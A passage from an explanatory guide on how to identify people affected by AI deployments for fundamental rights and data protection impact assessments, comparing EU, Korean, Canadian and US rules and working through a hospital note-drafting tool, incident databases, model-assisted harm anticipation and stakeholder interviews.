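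The duty to consult is narrower. The bank must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", and it may hold back if asking would harm its commercial interests or the security of the processing. This is a weak duty, but it is more than Article 27 of the AI Act requires. Article 27 probably puts the partner on the list of affected people but doesn't require anyone to consult him, and the bank's duty to consult data subjects doesn't cover him either.

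The applicant's partner is not the only person the assessment can leave out. A self-employed woman who never applies because she hears that the bank's model disadvantages people like her leaves no data. The applicant's children are missing unless the form asks about them. If the form asks for the partner's name and income, he becomes a data subject and the assessment must fully cover him. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, so a bank that complies by not asking about relatives also reduces the number of people whose risks it must analyse.

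The two assessments overlap, so a deployer will want to do the work once. Under the original Article 27(4), the rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection one. The amended wording, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lets the deployer cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts, if these already meet an obligation under Article 27. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) welcomes this as a compromise. During the negotiations, there was a risk that data protection assessments would in effect replace the rights assessment. ECNL objects that data protection assessments are not published and do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively in practice.

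Under the compromise, a list of data subjects satisfies part (c) only if nobody else is likely to be affected, so a bank that pastes in such a list has not necessarily complied. Combined forms make this mistake easy. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, opens with the personal data processed, the processing operations and the actors involved in the processing. It also has a heading for the opinion of data subjects. Someone who completes the form in order will think about data for many pages before reaching fundamental rights, and by then may have a fixed idea of who is involved. Writing part (c) first, on a separate sheet, would avoid this.

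### South Korea's definition

Unlike the text the EU's negotiators agreed on, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines an affected person. The definition covers anyone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service, even if they neither use the system nor are the subject of its decision. Because it requires a significant effect, it is narrower than the European Parliament's abandoned text.

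The Act treats loan screening as a possible "high-impact" use of AI, a category roughly equivalent to the EU's "high-risk". A company offering a high-impact product or service must make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand. This duty is softer than the EU's. Under the enforcement decree, the assessment should identify the individuals or groups whose fundamental rights the product may affect, and the rights in question. An assessor who follows the decree would start with everyone whose rights might be affected, and only later ask whether the effect is significant. This order makes sense because the size of an effect is hard to judge before anyone has looked into it.

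Korean rights groups think the definition makes little practical difference. When the Korean Act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and three other organisations objected that it mainly protected "users", meaning the hospitals, financial companies and public institutions that buy AI systems (the EU's AI Act calls them deployers), and hardly protected the people the systems are used on. If the critics are right, a Korean bank that buys a scoring tool for its own use may have no duty to assess it, so the organisation closest to the affected people would not have to apply the definition. The task would fall to the company that sold the tool, which knows less about the bank's customers and nothing about their families.

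### Canada, the US government and Colorado

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that use automated systems in making administrative decisions about people or businesses. It comes from the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which departments have had to follow since April 2020. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement. Departments must publish the results.

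The levels depend on how strongly a decision affects, among other things, the rights and health of individuals or communities, the economic interests of "individuals, entities, or communities", and the sustainability of an ecosystem. This list is wider than Article 27 because it can cover effects on companies and harm to nature that violates nobody's rights. If a federal department ran the loan scheme, both the partner's loss and the second lender's would fit under economic interests. But the levels measure how serious the effects are, and a department can rate those effects as moderate while considering only the applicant.

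In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on US federal agencies' use of AI. A system is high-impact under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights or access to credit, housing or employment. Before using such a system, agencies must complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data and its potential impacts. The memorandum also calls for feedback from end users and the public.

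The memorandum it replaced, from March 2024, told agencies to document the stakeholders whom the system would affect most and to consult affected communities. Agencies can still do both, but the newer wording refers to "the public", a group so large that an agency could comply by posting an open web form, which the partner of a refused borrower is unlikely to find.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers of high-risk systems, including lenders, to assess whether a system created a risk of discrimination. A later statute, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the assessments with transparency duties, according to Aona AI, a company that sells AI risk tools. Aona AI still advises businesses to write an assessment as evidence that they acted reasonably, though it has an interest in that advice. Its template covers more than most of the laws above, with a section for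 every group the system touches.

### The partner's place under each rule

The table applies each rule to the same facts. The bank is private, its model has led to a refusal, and it holds no data about the applicant's partner. Where a rule binds only government bodies, the last column is filled in as if a government body had made the loan decision.

| Rule | Does it make the private bank assess? | Does the partner have to be considered? |
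|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Probably, if the use of the score is likely to affect his fundamental rights |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes | Not in the analysis of risks; the safeguards must take account of "other persons concerned" |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Perhaps, and only as a duty to make an effort | Yes, if the refusal may affect his fundamental rights |
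| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | No, federal departments only | His loss fits under the economic interests of individuals, but nothing singles him out |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No, federal agencies only | Not by name; he could comment as a member of the public |
| Colorado, SB 189 | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, since there is no required assessment |

The bank in the EU could defend leaving out someone who would live with the applicant only by arguing that none of that person's rights are at stake. It would have to argue this before knowing why the model refuses people, since the assessment comes before first use. Listing "people who would live with the applicant" takes one line under (c) and some thought under (d). If the bank still leaves them out, the exclusion record should give the actual reason, for example that tests found no sign of discrimination. "Not a data subject"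 would not be an adequate reason, because that category comes from data protection law rather than the law that requires this assessment.

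## Making the first list by tracing the deployment's effects

Article 27 gives no method for finding affected people, so the assessors need their own. They can trace what the system takes in, what it produces and what it needs to run, and list everyone they find.

For example, a hospital might buy a tool that drafts clinical notes. An app records the consultation and turns the speech into text, and a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) writes a draft. The doctor corrects and signs it, and the note goes into the patient's record. Ziems and colleagues use a tool like this to show that a language model affects people other than its users. They name patients, families or carers, insurers and hospital administrators, but end the list with "and so on", so the assessors have to work out who else is affected.

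### Describing the use and drawing the boundary

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) describes a use by who uses the system, for what purpose, and where. Microsoft lets its teams give a setting as general as "at work", which is reasonable for a provider that cannot know all its customers. But the hospital knows its own clinics and should record the details that change who is affected, such as whether patients bring relatives or interpreters, whether a nurse is in the room, who pays for the treatment, and which other hospitals can open the record.

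The description of the deployment should match what people actually do. The contract may state that doctors read every draft before signing, but a doctor who sees a patient every ten minutes may sign some of them unread. Someone who spent a morning in the clinic would probably notice this. The unread drafts would most affect the clinicians who treat the patient later, because they would be relying on notes that no doctor had checked.

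The assessors should also write down uses nobody has planned. Microsoft recommends listing every use the team can think of, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", and sorting them afterwards. For example, hospital managers might use the recordings to check whether nurses follow procedure, or an insurer might search the notes for reasons to refuse claims.

Next, the assessors decide where the system begins and ends. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), allows an organisation to assess a whole system or a single component. If several AI systems are connected, the organisation should consider assessing them together. Suppose the hospital also has software that reads the notes and proposes billing codes. If the software works on drafts that nobody has looked at, the two tools behave as one system and belong in one assessment. If a doctor signs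 each note first and a member of staff reviews each code, the billing software can have its own assessment.

A workable rule is to treat the system as ending at the first point where a person has a realistic chance to change or reject the output. The system should begin with the first thing it collects, which here is sound. A team that starts from the transcript will overlook people whose voices the microphone picked up. The boundary defines only the system, and most of the people the system affects will be outside it.

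### Five paths outward

The assessors follow five paths from that boundary. For each path, the table gives a question to ask and a rule for when to take another step.

| Path | Question | Take another step if |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Whose words, images or records does the system use, and who has to label or listen to them? | the data reveal something about another person, or someone will keep them for another purpose |
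| People judged | About whom will somebody make a decision or form an opinion with the output's help? | the decision changes what another person receives or has to do |
| People who receive or appear in outputs | Where does each output go, who acts on it, and whom does it name or show? | the recipient passes it on, or acts on it without an independent check |
| People whose work or market position changes | Who will have less, more or different work, and who will gain or lose customers? | the work or the cost moves to someone else |
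| People near the equipment | What equipment does the deployment need, where is it, and who lives or works beside it? | the deployment adds noticeably to the site's noise, pollution, or use of power and water |

The app's data can include people other than the patient. A patient who is asked about her family may mention that her father had bowel cancer at 45 and that her brother drinks heavily. Both facts may end up in the note, so both men belong on the list, even if neither has ever been to the hospital. The app also records anyone who came with her.

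On the provider's side, Ziems and colleagues also describe annotators, who label data or rank a model's outputs; safety workers, who may spend long periods with disturbing material; and people whose online writing went into the training data, often without their knowledge. One more hospital using the tool changes little for most of these people, because the provider has already trained the model. The effect is greater if the contract lets the provider keep the hospital's recordings to improve its product, because someone may then have to listen to consultations about abuse or a dying child. The assessors should ask the provider about this. If they get no answer, they should list the workers anyway and mark the effect as unknown.

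The judgement path applies even though the tool doesn't score anyone, because other people will make decisions based on the note. Suppose a patient says that he manages at home only because his daughter comes every day, and the draft reads "manages at home". The hospital may then not arrange any home help, and the daughter will have to keep coming. She is one step beyond the patient, but she belongs on the list because the decision changes what she has to do. Managers could also use the tool to judge the doctors, for instance by comparing how long each takes to sign a note.

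*Outputs.* This path is the longest at the hospital. A nurse gives the medicine the note mentions. A clinical coder translates the note into billing codes, which determine what the insurer pays. Other clinicians read the note months or years later. How far the assessors should follow an output depends on whether anyone checks it. If the draft contains the wrong dose, a pharmacist who compares it with the prescription may notice. A coder may have only the note, so a treatment the tool invented could reach the insurer unchallenged. A clinician who reads the note three years later can't ask the doctor what the patient really said. Chains in which AI agents read and act on the notes are harder to follow, and a later section covers them.

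*Work and markets.* The doctors will probably type less and proofread more. The hospital may no longer need secretaries or an outside firm to type up dictated notes. Work can also shift to the nurses and coders, who will have more to read if the drafts are longer than the notes doctors used to write. The insurer's other customers are affected less directly. If fuller notes support more expensive codes, the insurer will pay more and may raise its premiums. Each step is easy to explain, so these customers go on the first list, although the cut-off rule may well remove them later.

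The app's equipment includes the microphone and the provider's data centre. If only a curtain separates two beds, the app may record a patient in the next bay who has never heard of it. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a "community of place", whose members live or work in the same area, from a "community of interest", whose members share activities, identities or concerns and may live far apart. Coders and people with diabetes are communities of interest, and the hospital can reach many of them through their associations. The data centre's neighbours are a community of place and may have no connection with the hospital, so the hospital has to find out where the data centre is before it can list them.

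On every path, the assessors should compare the tool with how the hospital works now. Coders already rely on notes that doctors type, and those notes contain mistakes too. The coders belong on the list because the tool may change the number or kind of mistakes. It also helps to write each connection as a sentence in which somebody does something, such as "the coder reads the invented treatment and bills for it". If nobody can write that sentence, the assessors are probably guessing at the connection.

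### The first list for the hospital

The hospital's list now looks like this:

| Party | Path | Effect to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who use the tool | Work, judged | Less typing and more checking; blame for errors in notes they sign; comparison by managers |
| Patients | Data, judged, outputs | Recordings of what they say; treatment and insurance payments that depend on the note |
| People who come with patients | Data | Recordings of their voices |
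| Relatives named in notes | Data, outputs | Private facts, or mistakes, in a record they may never see |
| Family carers | Judged (second step) | More unpaid care if a note understates what the patient needs |
| Nurses | Data, outputs, work | Instructions that may be wrong; longer notes to read; possible monitoring |
| Later clinicians | Outputs | Treatment based on a mistake they cannot detect |
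| Coders | Outputs, work | Codes that depend on the tool's wording; longer notes to read |
| Hospital administrators | Outputs | Income and statistics that depend on the notes |
| Insurers | Outputs | Payments that depend on the codes |
| The insurers' other customers | Work and markets (second step) | Higher premiums if billing rises |
| Secretaries and the typing firm | Work and markets | Lost hours or a lost contract |
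| People in the training data | Data | Probably nothing new from this deployment |
| The provider's annotators and safety workers | Data | Distressing recordings, if the provider keeps them |
| Patients in the next bay | Equipment | Accidental recording |
| Neighbours of the data centre | Equipment | A share of its noise, pollution, and use of power and water |

Only the doctors in the first row operate the tool. The nurses, later clinicians, coders, administrators and insurers are downstream agents because they act on the notes. The brother who drinks is a third party, and he is worse off than the patient in one respect, because she can ask to see her record and correct it.

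The list is deliberately inclusive. The assessors should not shorten it yet, because they haven't estimated how many people each row covers or how badly the tool could affect them. When they do shorten it, they will probably remove the people in the training data first, for the reason given in the table.

### What the published methods would find

A hospital could also start from a published method. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) has a table with ten numbered rows for stakeholders and columns for the benefits and harms to each. The team fills in the table again for every intended use. The guide supplies prompts for identifying direct and indirect stakeholders, though Microsoft adds that which category someone belongs to is not necessarily important. This is sensible, since a team could spend a long time debating whether a coder is a direct or indirect stakeholder.

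The template also has more specific questions. "Who will use the outputs of the system to make decisions?" leads to the later clinicians, coders and insurers, and "Who will decisions be made about?" leads to the patients. But these questions apply only if the outputs are meant to inform decisions, and a team that regards notes as paperwork might enter "N/A". Another question, "Who will use or be exposed to the system?", would cover people who come with patients, but Microsoft reserves it for systems that imitate human contact or produce images, sound or video that could pass as authentic, so it doesn't apply to a tool that writes notes. A similar set of prompts, which johnmaeda (2023) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes people "evaluated or monitored by the system, whether or not by choice", which would cover the doctors whom managers compare on speed.

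Microsoft's template has no question about lost work or physical equipment, and its section on data covers whether there are enough suitable data sets, not the people in them. It can also miss people affected by uses the team didn't intend. In the guide's worked example, a system predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. Insurers might use the predictions to refuse payment for longer stays, but the team has neither designed nor tested the system for that, so the guide classes it as an "unsupported use". The template's stakeholder table covers only intended uses, and its box for unsupported uses has no column for the people affected. The team does report the insurers' use to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI as sensitive, so somebody would look at it. A hospital should still list the people affected by unsupported uses in the same table as everyone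 else, because a refused claim harms the patient whether or not the designers intended that use.

ISO/IEC 42005 covers more parties than Article 27, including the insurer and the typing firm. ISO/IEC defines an interested party as a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected". This definition also covers a patient in the next bay who fears that the app is recording her, even if it isn't. The standard's introduction mentions environmental harm and unwanted workforce cuts among the concerns about AI, which suggest including the data centre and the secretaries.

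The published version of the ISO/IEC standard separates "directly affected" parties from "other relevant" ones. In a piece titled *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm CMS says a good assessment includes consulting both directly and indirectly affected parties. The standard also recommends considering a fresh assessment when the users, the setting or the interested parties change, so the hospital should revisit its list if it extends the tool to a psychiatric ward. *Impact Matters!* (2026), a paper on auditing AI projects, describes the standard as guidance on which topics to include. An assessor who follows it will know to include indirectly affected parties but will still need a way to identify them.

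The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In the part called Map, an organisation records the system's purposes, users and settings, and its possible effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. "Organisations" should remind the hospital to list the insurer and the typing firm, and "the planet" may remind it to list the data centre. But almost everyone else in the hospital's table is an individual, so the categories give little help to someone who has listed the patient but not thought of her brother. NIST also uses "third party" mainly for outside suppliers of software and data, so relatives don't appear under that term either.

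*HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is a non-binding method for assessing what an AI system may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method starts with "persons or groups who may be affected by, or may affect, the system". The team can identify them from internal papers such as the business case, with desk research if necessary. The hospital's business case would probably mention doctors and savings, and perhaps patients.

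Later steps cover more people. The Council suggests including the views of people who are at disproportionate risk, particularly vulnerable, or unable to influence the system much. The relatives named in notes fit the last description well. Other questions cover people the system will affect in future, knock-on effects, and the combined impact of similar systems on the environment or public health. These might prompt the team to list the family carers and the data centre's neighbours. The typing firm is harder to place because losing a contract is not normally a human rights matter.

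A team decides whether and how much to consult outsiders based partly on the risks it found before consulting anyone. If its first list omits the relatives, the tool will look less risky, and the team will have less reason to hold the consultation where someone might have mentioned them. The hospital can avoid this by tracing the five paths before it judges how serious the risks are.

Of the four methods, Microsoft's is probably the easiest for a busy team to use and the best at finding people who act on the output. HUDERIA helps more with finding people who have little power, and the ISO/IEC and NIST documents are more likely to prompt a team to consider companies and the environment. A hospital that used only one of them could easily miss several rows of the table, so it makes sense to trace the paths first and then check the list against the published prompts.

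### Toolkits that named outsiders but not how to find them

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023), an influential criticism of earlier methods first posted in 2022, analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics, including software, worksheets and guides. The researchers collected the toolkits in May and June 2021, partly by typing phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" into Google, as someone looking for help at work might. Technology companies had produced 16 of them.

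Many of the toolkits called for contact with people outside the company, and Wong and colleagues give three examples. Microsoft's *harms modeling* includes the question "Who are the non-customer stakeholders?", and then questions about what they value and how the technology could harm them. Microsoft's Community Jury, a method for discussing a product with the people it affects, calls for participants who represent the community where the product will be used. Google's Model Cards, short information sheets about AI models, are meant for "everyone", expert or not. None of the three came with guidance on identifying specific stakeholders or working with them. Microsoft's follow-up questions could help a team consider the patient's brother, for instance, only if somebody had already thought of him.

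Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety, included only those in English, and could not confirm how widely companies used each one, so the study can't show what share of all toolkits had this gap. They also read the toolkits without watching anyone use them, and an experienced team may well have made good lists despite poor instructions. But the finding is credible for the three examples, two of which came from Microsoft, where one of the researchers worked.

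Newer methods have filled part of the gap. Microsoft published its guide, with prompts for both kinds of stakeholder, about a year after the researchers collected their sample. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) presents HEAT, a toolkit with instructions for identifying direct stakeholders, including end users and decision subjects, and indirect ones, such as regulators, civil society organisations and "associated parties". The brother would have to count as an "associated party", and the secretaries don't clearly fit any of these groups.

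*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) comes closer to tracing because it treats identifying stakeholders as a separate task and links research activities to the people they affect. It follows outputs to a second step by including other researchers who reuse the work and "inherit any embedded harms". But it is written for research projects, so a hospital would have to adapt it.

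A language model can also produce a list in seconds. For a system that screens loan applications, the list in the paper by Tantalaki and colleagues includes the applicant's family and friends as well as other banks, so it would have included the partner and the second lender in the earlier loan example. It omits people in the training data or near the equipment, and one entry is just "society". A generated list is a useful starting point, but the assessors still have to write down how each party is affected so that a reviewer can tell a real connection from a plausible guess.

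The Council of Europe published HUDERIA in April 2026 without the questions meant to guide the identification of stakeholders, which were to be developed and adopted during the year. Their working title refers to "relative stakeholder salience", and salience can favour people who already have power, as the supermarket example showed. The Council's emphasis on people with little influence should help to prevent that, if the questions reflect it.

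Assessors have much better advice on what kinds of people to look for than they did in 2021. They have less advice on identifying the particular people of each kind around one deployment, and on deciding how many steps of its effects to trace. It is also unclear how much the prompts improve the lists that teams make. A hospital group could run a simple test by giving one team the prompts and another a blank table, then comparing both lists with the complaints that arrive in the tool's first year.

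## Finding the people the first list misses

The hospital's assessors traced the note-writing tool's effects from their desks, so their first list contains only people they thought of. To find others, they can search records of past AI incidents, ask a language model for suggestions, and talk to people who know the clinics.

### Searching incident records

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI systems. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), most of its contributors submit news articles they come across about incidents. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find reports in other languages. People also review the cases in the AIAAIC Repository, while the Organisation for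 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news reports automatically.

A new product has no incident record, so the assessors should search for past incidents by type of use. The hospital could try "medical records", "transcription" and "diagnosis". For each incident, the assessors list everyone the news reports describe as harmed or blamed, then ask whether anyone is in the same position with their own tool.

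*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in hospital use than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers had been able to tailor the model. The first list leaves out the hospital's IT staff, who will set up the note templates and could attract the same kind of blame.

The labels in a database leave people out, so it helps to read the reports themselves. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth describe the case of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They recorded two affected parties, the lawyer and his client. Their method allowed no more than two, so it left out the other side in the dispute and the judge, who may both have spent time looking for cases that didn't exist. In the hospital, the doctor who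 signs a false note corresponds to the lawyer, and the patient to the client. The insurer's staff, who have to work out whether a treatment ever took place, correspond to the judge.

Later reports about an incident can also add people to the list. When fake nude images of female students circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, the first public reaction that Richards and colleagues found was a letter from one parent to the others. Parents then organised meetings and pressed the school to act. An assessor who stopped at the first news story might have listed the students but missed their families.

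### Why studies disagree about who gets harmed

Three studies give different estimates of how much of the harm usually falls on people outside the obvious groups.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* covers 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Two researchers recorded up to two harms and two affected parties for each incident. Most of the incidents harmed non-users. The paper shows the split in a bar chart without percentages, but its counts of harms indicate the scale. Of the 802 harms recorded across twelve categories, 178 concern autonomy, mainly impersonation and the loss of copyright or of control over one's own likeness, and 106 concern politics and the economy. All but two of these 284 harms affected someone other than the user, or society at large, so harms to non-users in these two categories alone make up about 35% of the total.

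One coding rule probably inflates the result. If an incident caused more than two harms, the researchers kept the most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the party harmed, so a harm to society could displace a harm to a single user. The mix of incidents affects the result even more. In 198 of the 499 incidents, somebody used the system maliciously, often to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person), and the victim of a deepfake is rarely the person who made it.

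Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, whatever the type of AI. The public suffered harm in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. A schoolchild, for instance, may count as vulnerable because she is a child and as a member of the public because she has to go to school.

"The public" is also narrower than "non-users". It means people harmed during ordinary civic activities they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. Job applicants are in a separate group, called participants, and celebrities whose faces appear in deepfakes are in another. The share of incidents that harmed no users is more useful to an assessor. If 35% of incidents harmed users, the other 65% harmed only people or things outside that group, although some of those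 people were employees who may have operated the system at work.

Velázquez and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*. They analysed 639 incidents and, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system.

The two studies covered different systems. Velázquez and colleagues included many kinds of AI, and most of the harms they found were not malicious. When a driver-assistance system fails, the driver is both the user and a likely victim. The AI Incident Database lists dozens of Tesla crashes, and Richards and colleagues found that users were harmed in 76% of incidents where a large technology company both developed and deployed the system. By contrast, a study of speech generators found that most harms fell on people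 other than the user. This supports the idea that generative AI shifts harm towards non-users, although the study used only 35 incidents.

Different definitions could also explain part of the gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* counts people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. *AI Harmonics* treats job applicants as users if they consciously interact with the system. An applicant who answers a screening tool's questions and is unfairly rejected is a harmed user under that definition. If she never learns that a tool screened her, she is a harmed non-user under both definitions.

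The third difference is that Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas two people coded the 499. Deciding who was harmed seems to be harder than deciding what kind of harm occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models independently label a sample of incidents and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but 0.76 to 0.83 on who or what had suffered. Errors of that size could shift a percentage, but they are unlikely to turn a large majority into a small minority, so the choice of systems and the definitions probably matter more. Coding both sets of incidents with the same instructions could test this.

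The choice of incidents can change the results even within one study. Allmendinger and colleagues started with 9,001 incidents, 43% of which involved malicious actors or misuse. Among the 1,901 they could compare with company disclosures, the share was only 8%, largely because many misuse cases have no named company.

The hospital can't tell what to expect from any of these overall shares. Its tool is generative, but its doctors will use it in good faith and it is buying the tool from someone else, so it should look for incidents with a similar arrangement. In 37% of the incidents where Richards and colleagues could identify a developer and a different deployer, the deployer was a government institution and the public suffered the harm. A public hospital has more in common with those cases than with a car crash or a celebrity deepfake.

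### Harm that never makes the news

The databases depend on journalists, who prefer surprising or controversial stories. Richards and colleagues add that only a small fraction of published cases reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those come from reports in English. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, so their interests affect what the database contains. The database lists seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect the number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

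Some harms go unreported because somebody hides them. Staff who use a chatbot at work without permission have good reason to keep quiet when it goes wrong. In other cases, the victim doesn't know about the harm. For example, if a patient's notes wrongly describe the patient's brother as a heavy drinker, the brother can't report the error unless he learns of it.

Slow harm is the largest gap in incident records. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it is sudden. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* covers 499 incidents, with only one case each of job loss, pollution and excessive energy use. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", but its monitor still relies on news reports to find them. A hospital that relied on these records would have little reason to list its secretaries, whose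 hours may shrink a little every year, or the neighbours of the provider's data centre.

Users may also suffer slow harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* suggests that relying on generative AI for years could weaken people's critical thinking, or leave them addicted or isolated. If so, users bear a larger share of the harm than the incident counts suggest. The hospital therefore has reason to ask what happens to doctors who stop writing their own notes.

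The records also contain little from deployers, who might know which groups they had overlooked. Richards and colleagues checked 163 reports that the database's editors had marked as responses to incidents, and found that only five were official responses from the organisation responsible. Assessors can therefore add a group because of a past incident, but the lack of a recorded incident is a poor reason to remove one.

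### Asking a language model

Language models can suggest harms that have not happened yet. AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI) is a tool built by researchers from Microsoft and Harvard. The assessor describes the planned use, names some stakeholders and chooses types of error, such as a false rejection or a recurring mistake. A model then adds more stakeholders. The tool makes a table with stakeholders as rows and errors as columns, and the model writes a short story for each cell about how that stakeholder experiences that error. A model and paid members of the public then read the stories and describe the harms they find.

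The makers of AHA! did not publish its code or prompts, so Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) built an open version, AFRIA, which they describe in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*. AFRIA uses a model for every step. They tried it on hiring, loan applications, disease diagnosis, moderation of online posts and the monitoring of workplace messages.

Zhang and colleagues called a harm meaningful if it followed plausibly from the error, was really harmful, and affected the stakeholder in question. AFRIA filled 2,189 cells. About 91% of the stories made sense, and 93.7% of those led to a meaningful harm, almost the same as the 93% reported for AHA!. Roughly 85% of the cells were therefore usable.

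Some of the failures confuse one person with another. In one story, an employee who received toxic emails felt anxious because the system had missed her own toxic language, as if she had sent them. AFRIA did much worse when asked which fundamental rights were at stake. Only 58.2% of those answers were meaningful, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded those based on faulty stories. One answer concerned a hiring manager's right to non-discrimination, although the candidates were the ones at risk. The tool also rated almost every harm as severe and likely, so those ratings are useless for ranking groups.

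Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2024 and is far weaker than the models assessors can use now. They also failed to get a model to sort the harms into categories reliably. By 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5.5 to label incidents, and its labels agreed with a human coder's at 0.92 on the scale described above. The tasks differ, but newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes AFRIA made.

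A higher score of this kind still wouldn't show that a list is complete. The 93.7% measures whether the harms make sense for the stakeholders the tool named, so a tool that named only job applicants could score 100%. To test for omissions, the hospital could take a system it has used for several years, such as its old dictation software, and list every group that had a problem with it. It would then give a model only the original plan for that system and count how many of those groups the model names and how many others it invents.

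The wording of the prompt affects which people the model lists. AFRIA's prompt describes indirect stakeholders as people associated with direct stakeholders, or as larger community groups. This works well for finding relatives and neighbourhoods, but it gives the model no hint about the typing firm or the workers who label data for the provider. The assessors could instead ask a separate question about each of the five paths they traced earlier.

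Assessors should also compare the model's list with their own, because AFRIA treats the assessor's list as inspiration and may drop groups that the model rates as irrelevant. Those groups should stay on the list unless a person enters a reason in the exclusion record. Each group the model adds must pass the same test as those on the first list, which is a sentence saying who does what to whom. "Society loses trust" fails that test, but "A patient with a strong accent gets a note full of mistakes" passes, and the hospital can check such patients' notes in a trial.

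There is less evidence about how such tools affect their users. AHA!'s makers interviewed nine responsible AI practitioners and academics. Some thought the long lists of harms would help them convince decision makers, while others feared that colleagues would rely on the tool too heavily. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested *Farsight*, which appears beside the prompt as someone builds an AI application. It shows news articles about related incidents and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms that the person can edit. In a study with 42 developers of such applications, participants became better at identifying harms by themselves after using it, and said it encouraged them to think about end users and beyond immediate harms. This helps developers who were thinking mainly about the software, but an assessor also needs to think about people who never use the software.

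Models are trained largely on published text, so they are likely to share some of the databases' gaps. A model can describe what usually happens in hospitals, but somebody has to ask the receptionist at this hospital to find out that she reads letters aloud to patients who cannot read.

### Asking people

People who work with the hospital's current notes already know who suffers when a note is wrong. The table lists some people to approach and what they might add.

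| Source | What to ask or do | A group it might add |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and ward clerks | Ask who phones or comes back when a note is wrong | Patients who refuse the recording and have to wait for a doctor willing to type |
| Complaint files | Read two years of complaints about notes, including those that relatives made | People whose benefit claims depend on what the doctor wrote |
| Senior doctors | Ask what else writing notes is good for | Medical students, who learn to reason about a case by writing it up |
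| Patients and carers | Ask them to write a short story about the tool | Teenagers whose parents can read their records |

Frontline staff are the easiest to reach, and they can describe problems that nobody reported. They may also worry about their own jobs, and the assessors should list those worries as a separate effect. A manager shouldn't interview them, since a nurse who thinks the hospital will use the recordings to monitor her is unlikely to tell her boss.

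Complaint files add actual cases, with dates and consequences. But people complain only if they notice a mistake, know where to send a letter and feel able to write it. If a third of the patients speak another language at home and almost none of the complaints come from them, the assessors should contact those patients directly. Their notes may be fine, or nobody may have explained to them how to complain. Existing complaints also can't reveal problems that only the new tool will cause.

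Interviews can deal with those problems if people see the tool first. The assessors could let a patient or carer watch a mock consultation, read the draft note and mark anything that worries them. At the end of each interview they should ask, "Who else would have to deal with this?", and then approach the people named. A carer might lead them to a home-help agency, and the agency to a neighbour who keeps the spare key. But people tend to name others like themselves, so the assessors need several unrelated starting points.

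Scenario writing goes further, because participants decide what the story is about. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger surveyed 119 news readers, technology developers and content producers. They asked each person to write about how generative AI might affect the news, then compared the harms each group expected. They wanted to get beyond the opinions of developers and researchers, who have dominated this kind of forecasting.

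A hospital could do the same on a smaller scale. It might ask ten patients, ten carers and ten staff members to each write a half-page story, set three years after the tool arrives, in which something has gone wrong for somebody. The assessors then list every character in the stories, including minor ones. A teenager who tells the doctor something in confidence may be a minor character in a story about her mother, but she belongs on the list if her mother can open the record. The stories show what people can imagine, not what is likely, so the assessors still have to check each person's connection to the tool. People who struggle with writing could tell their story aloud.

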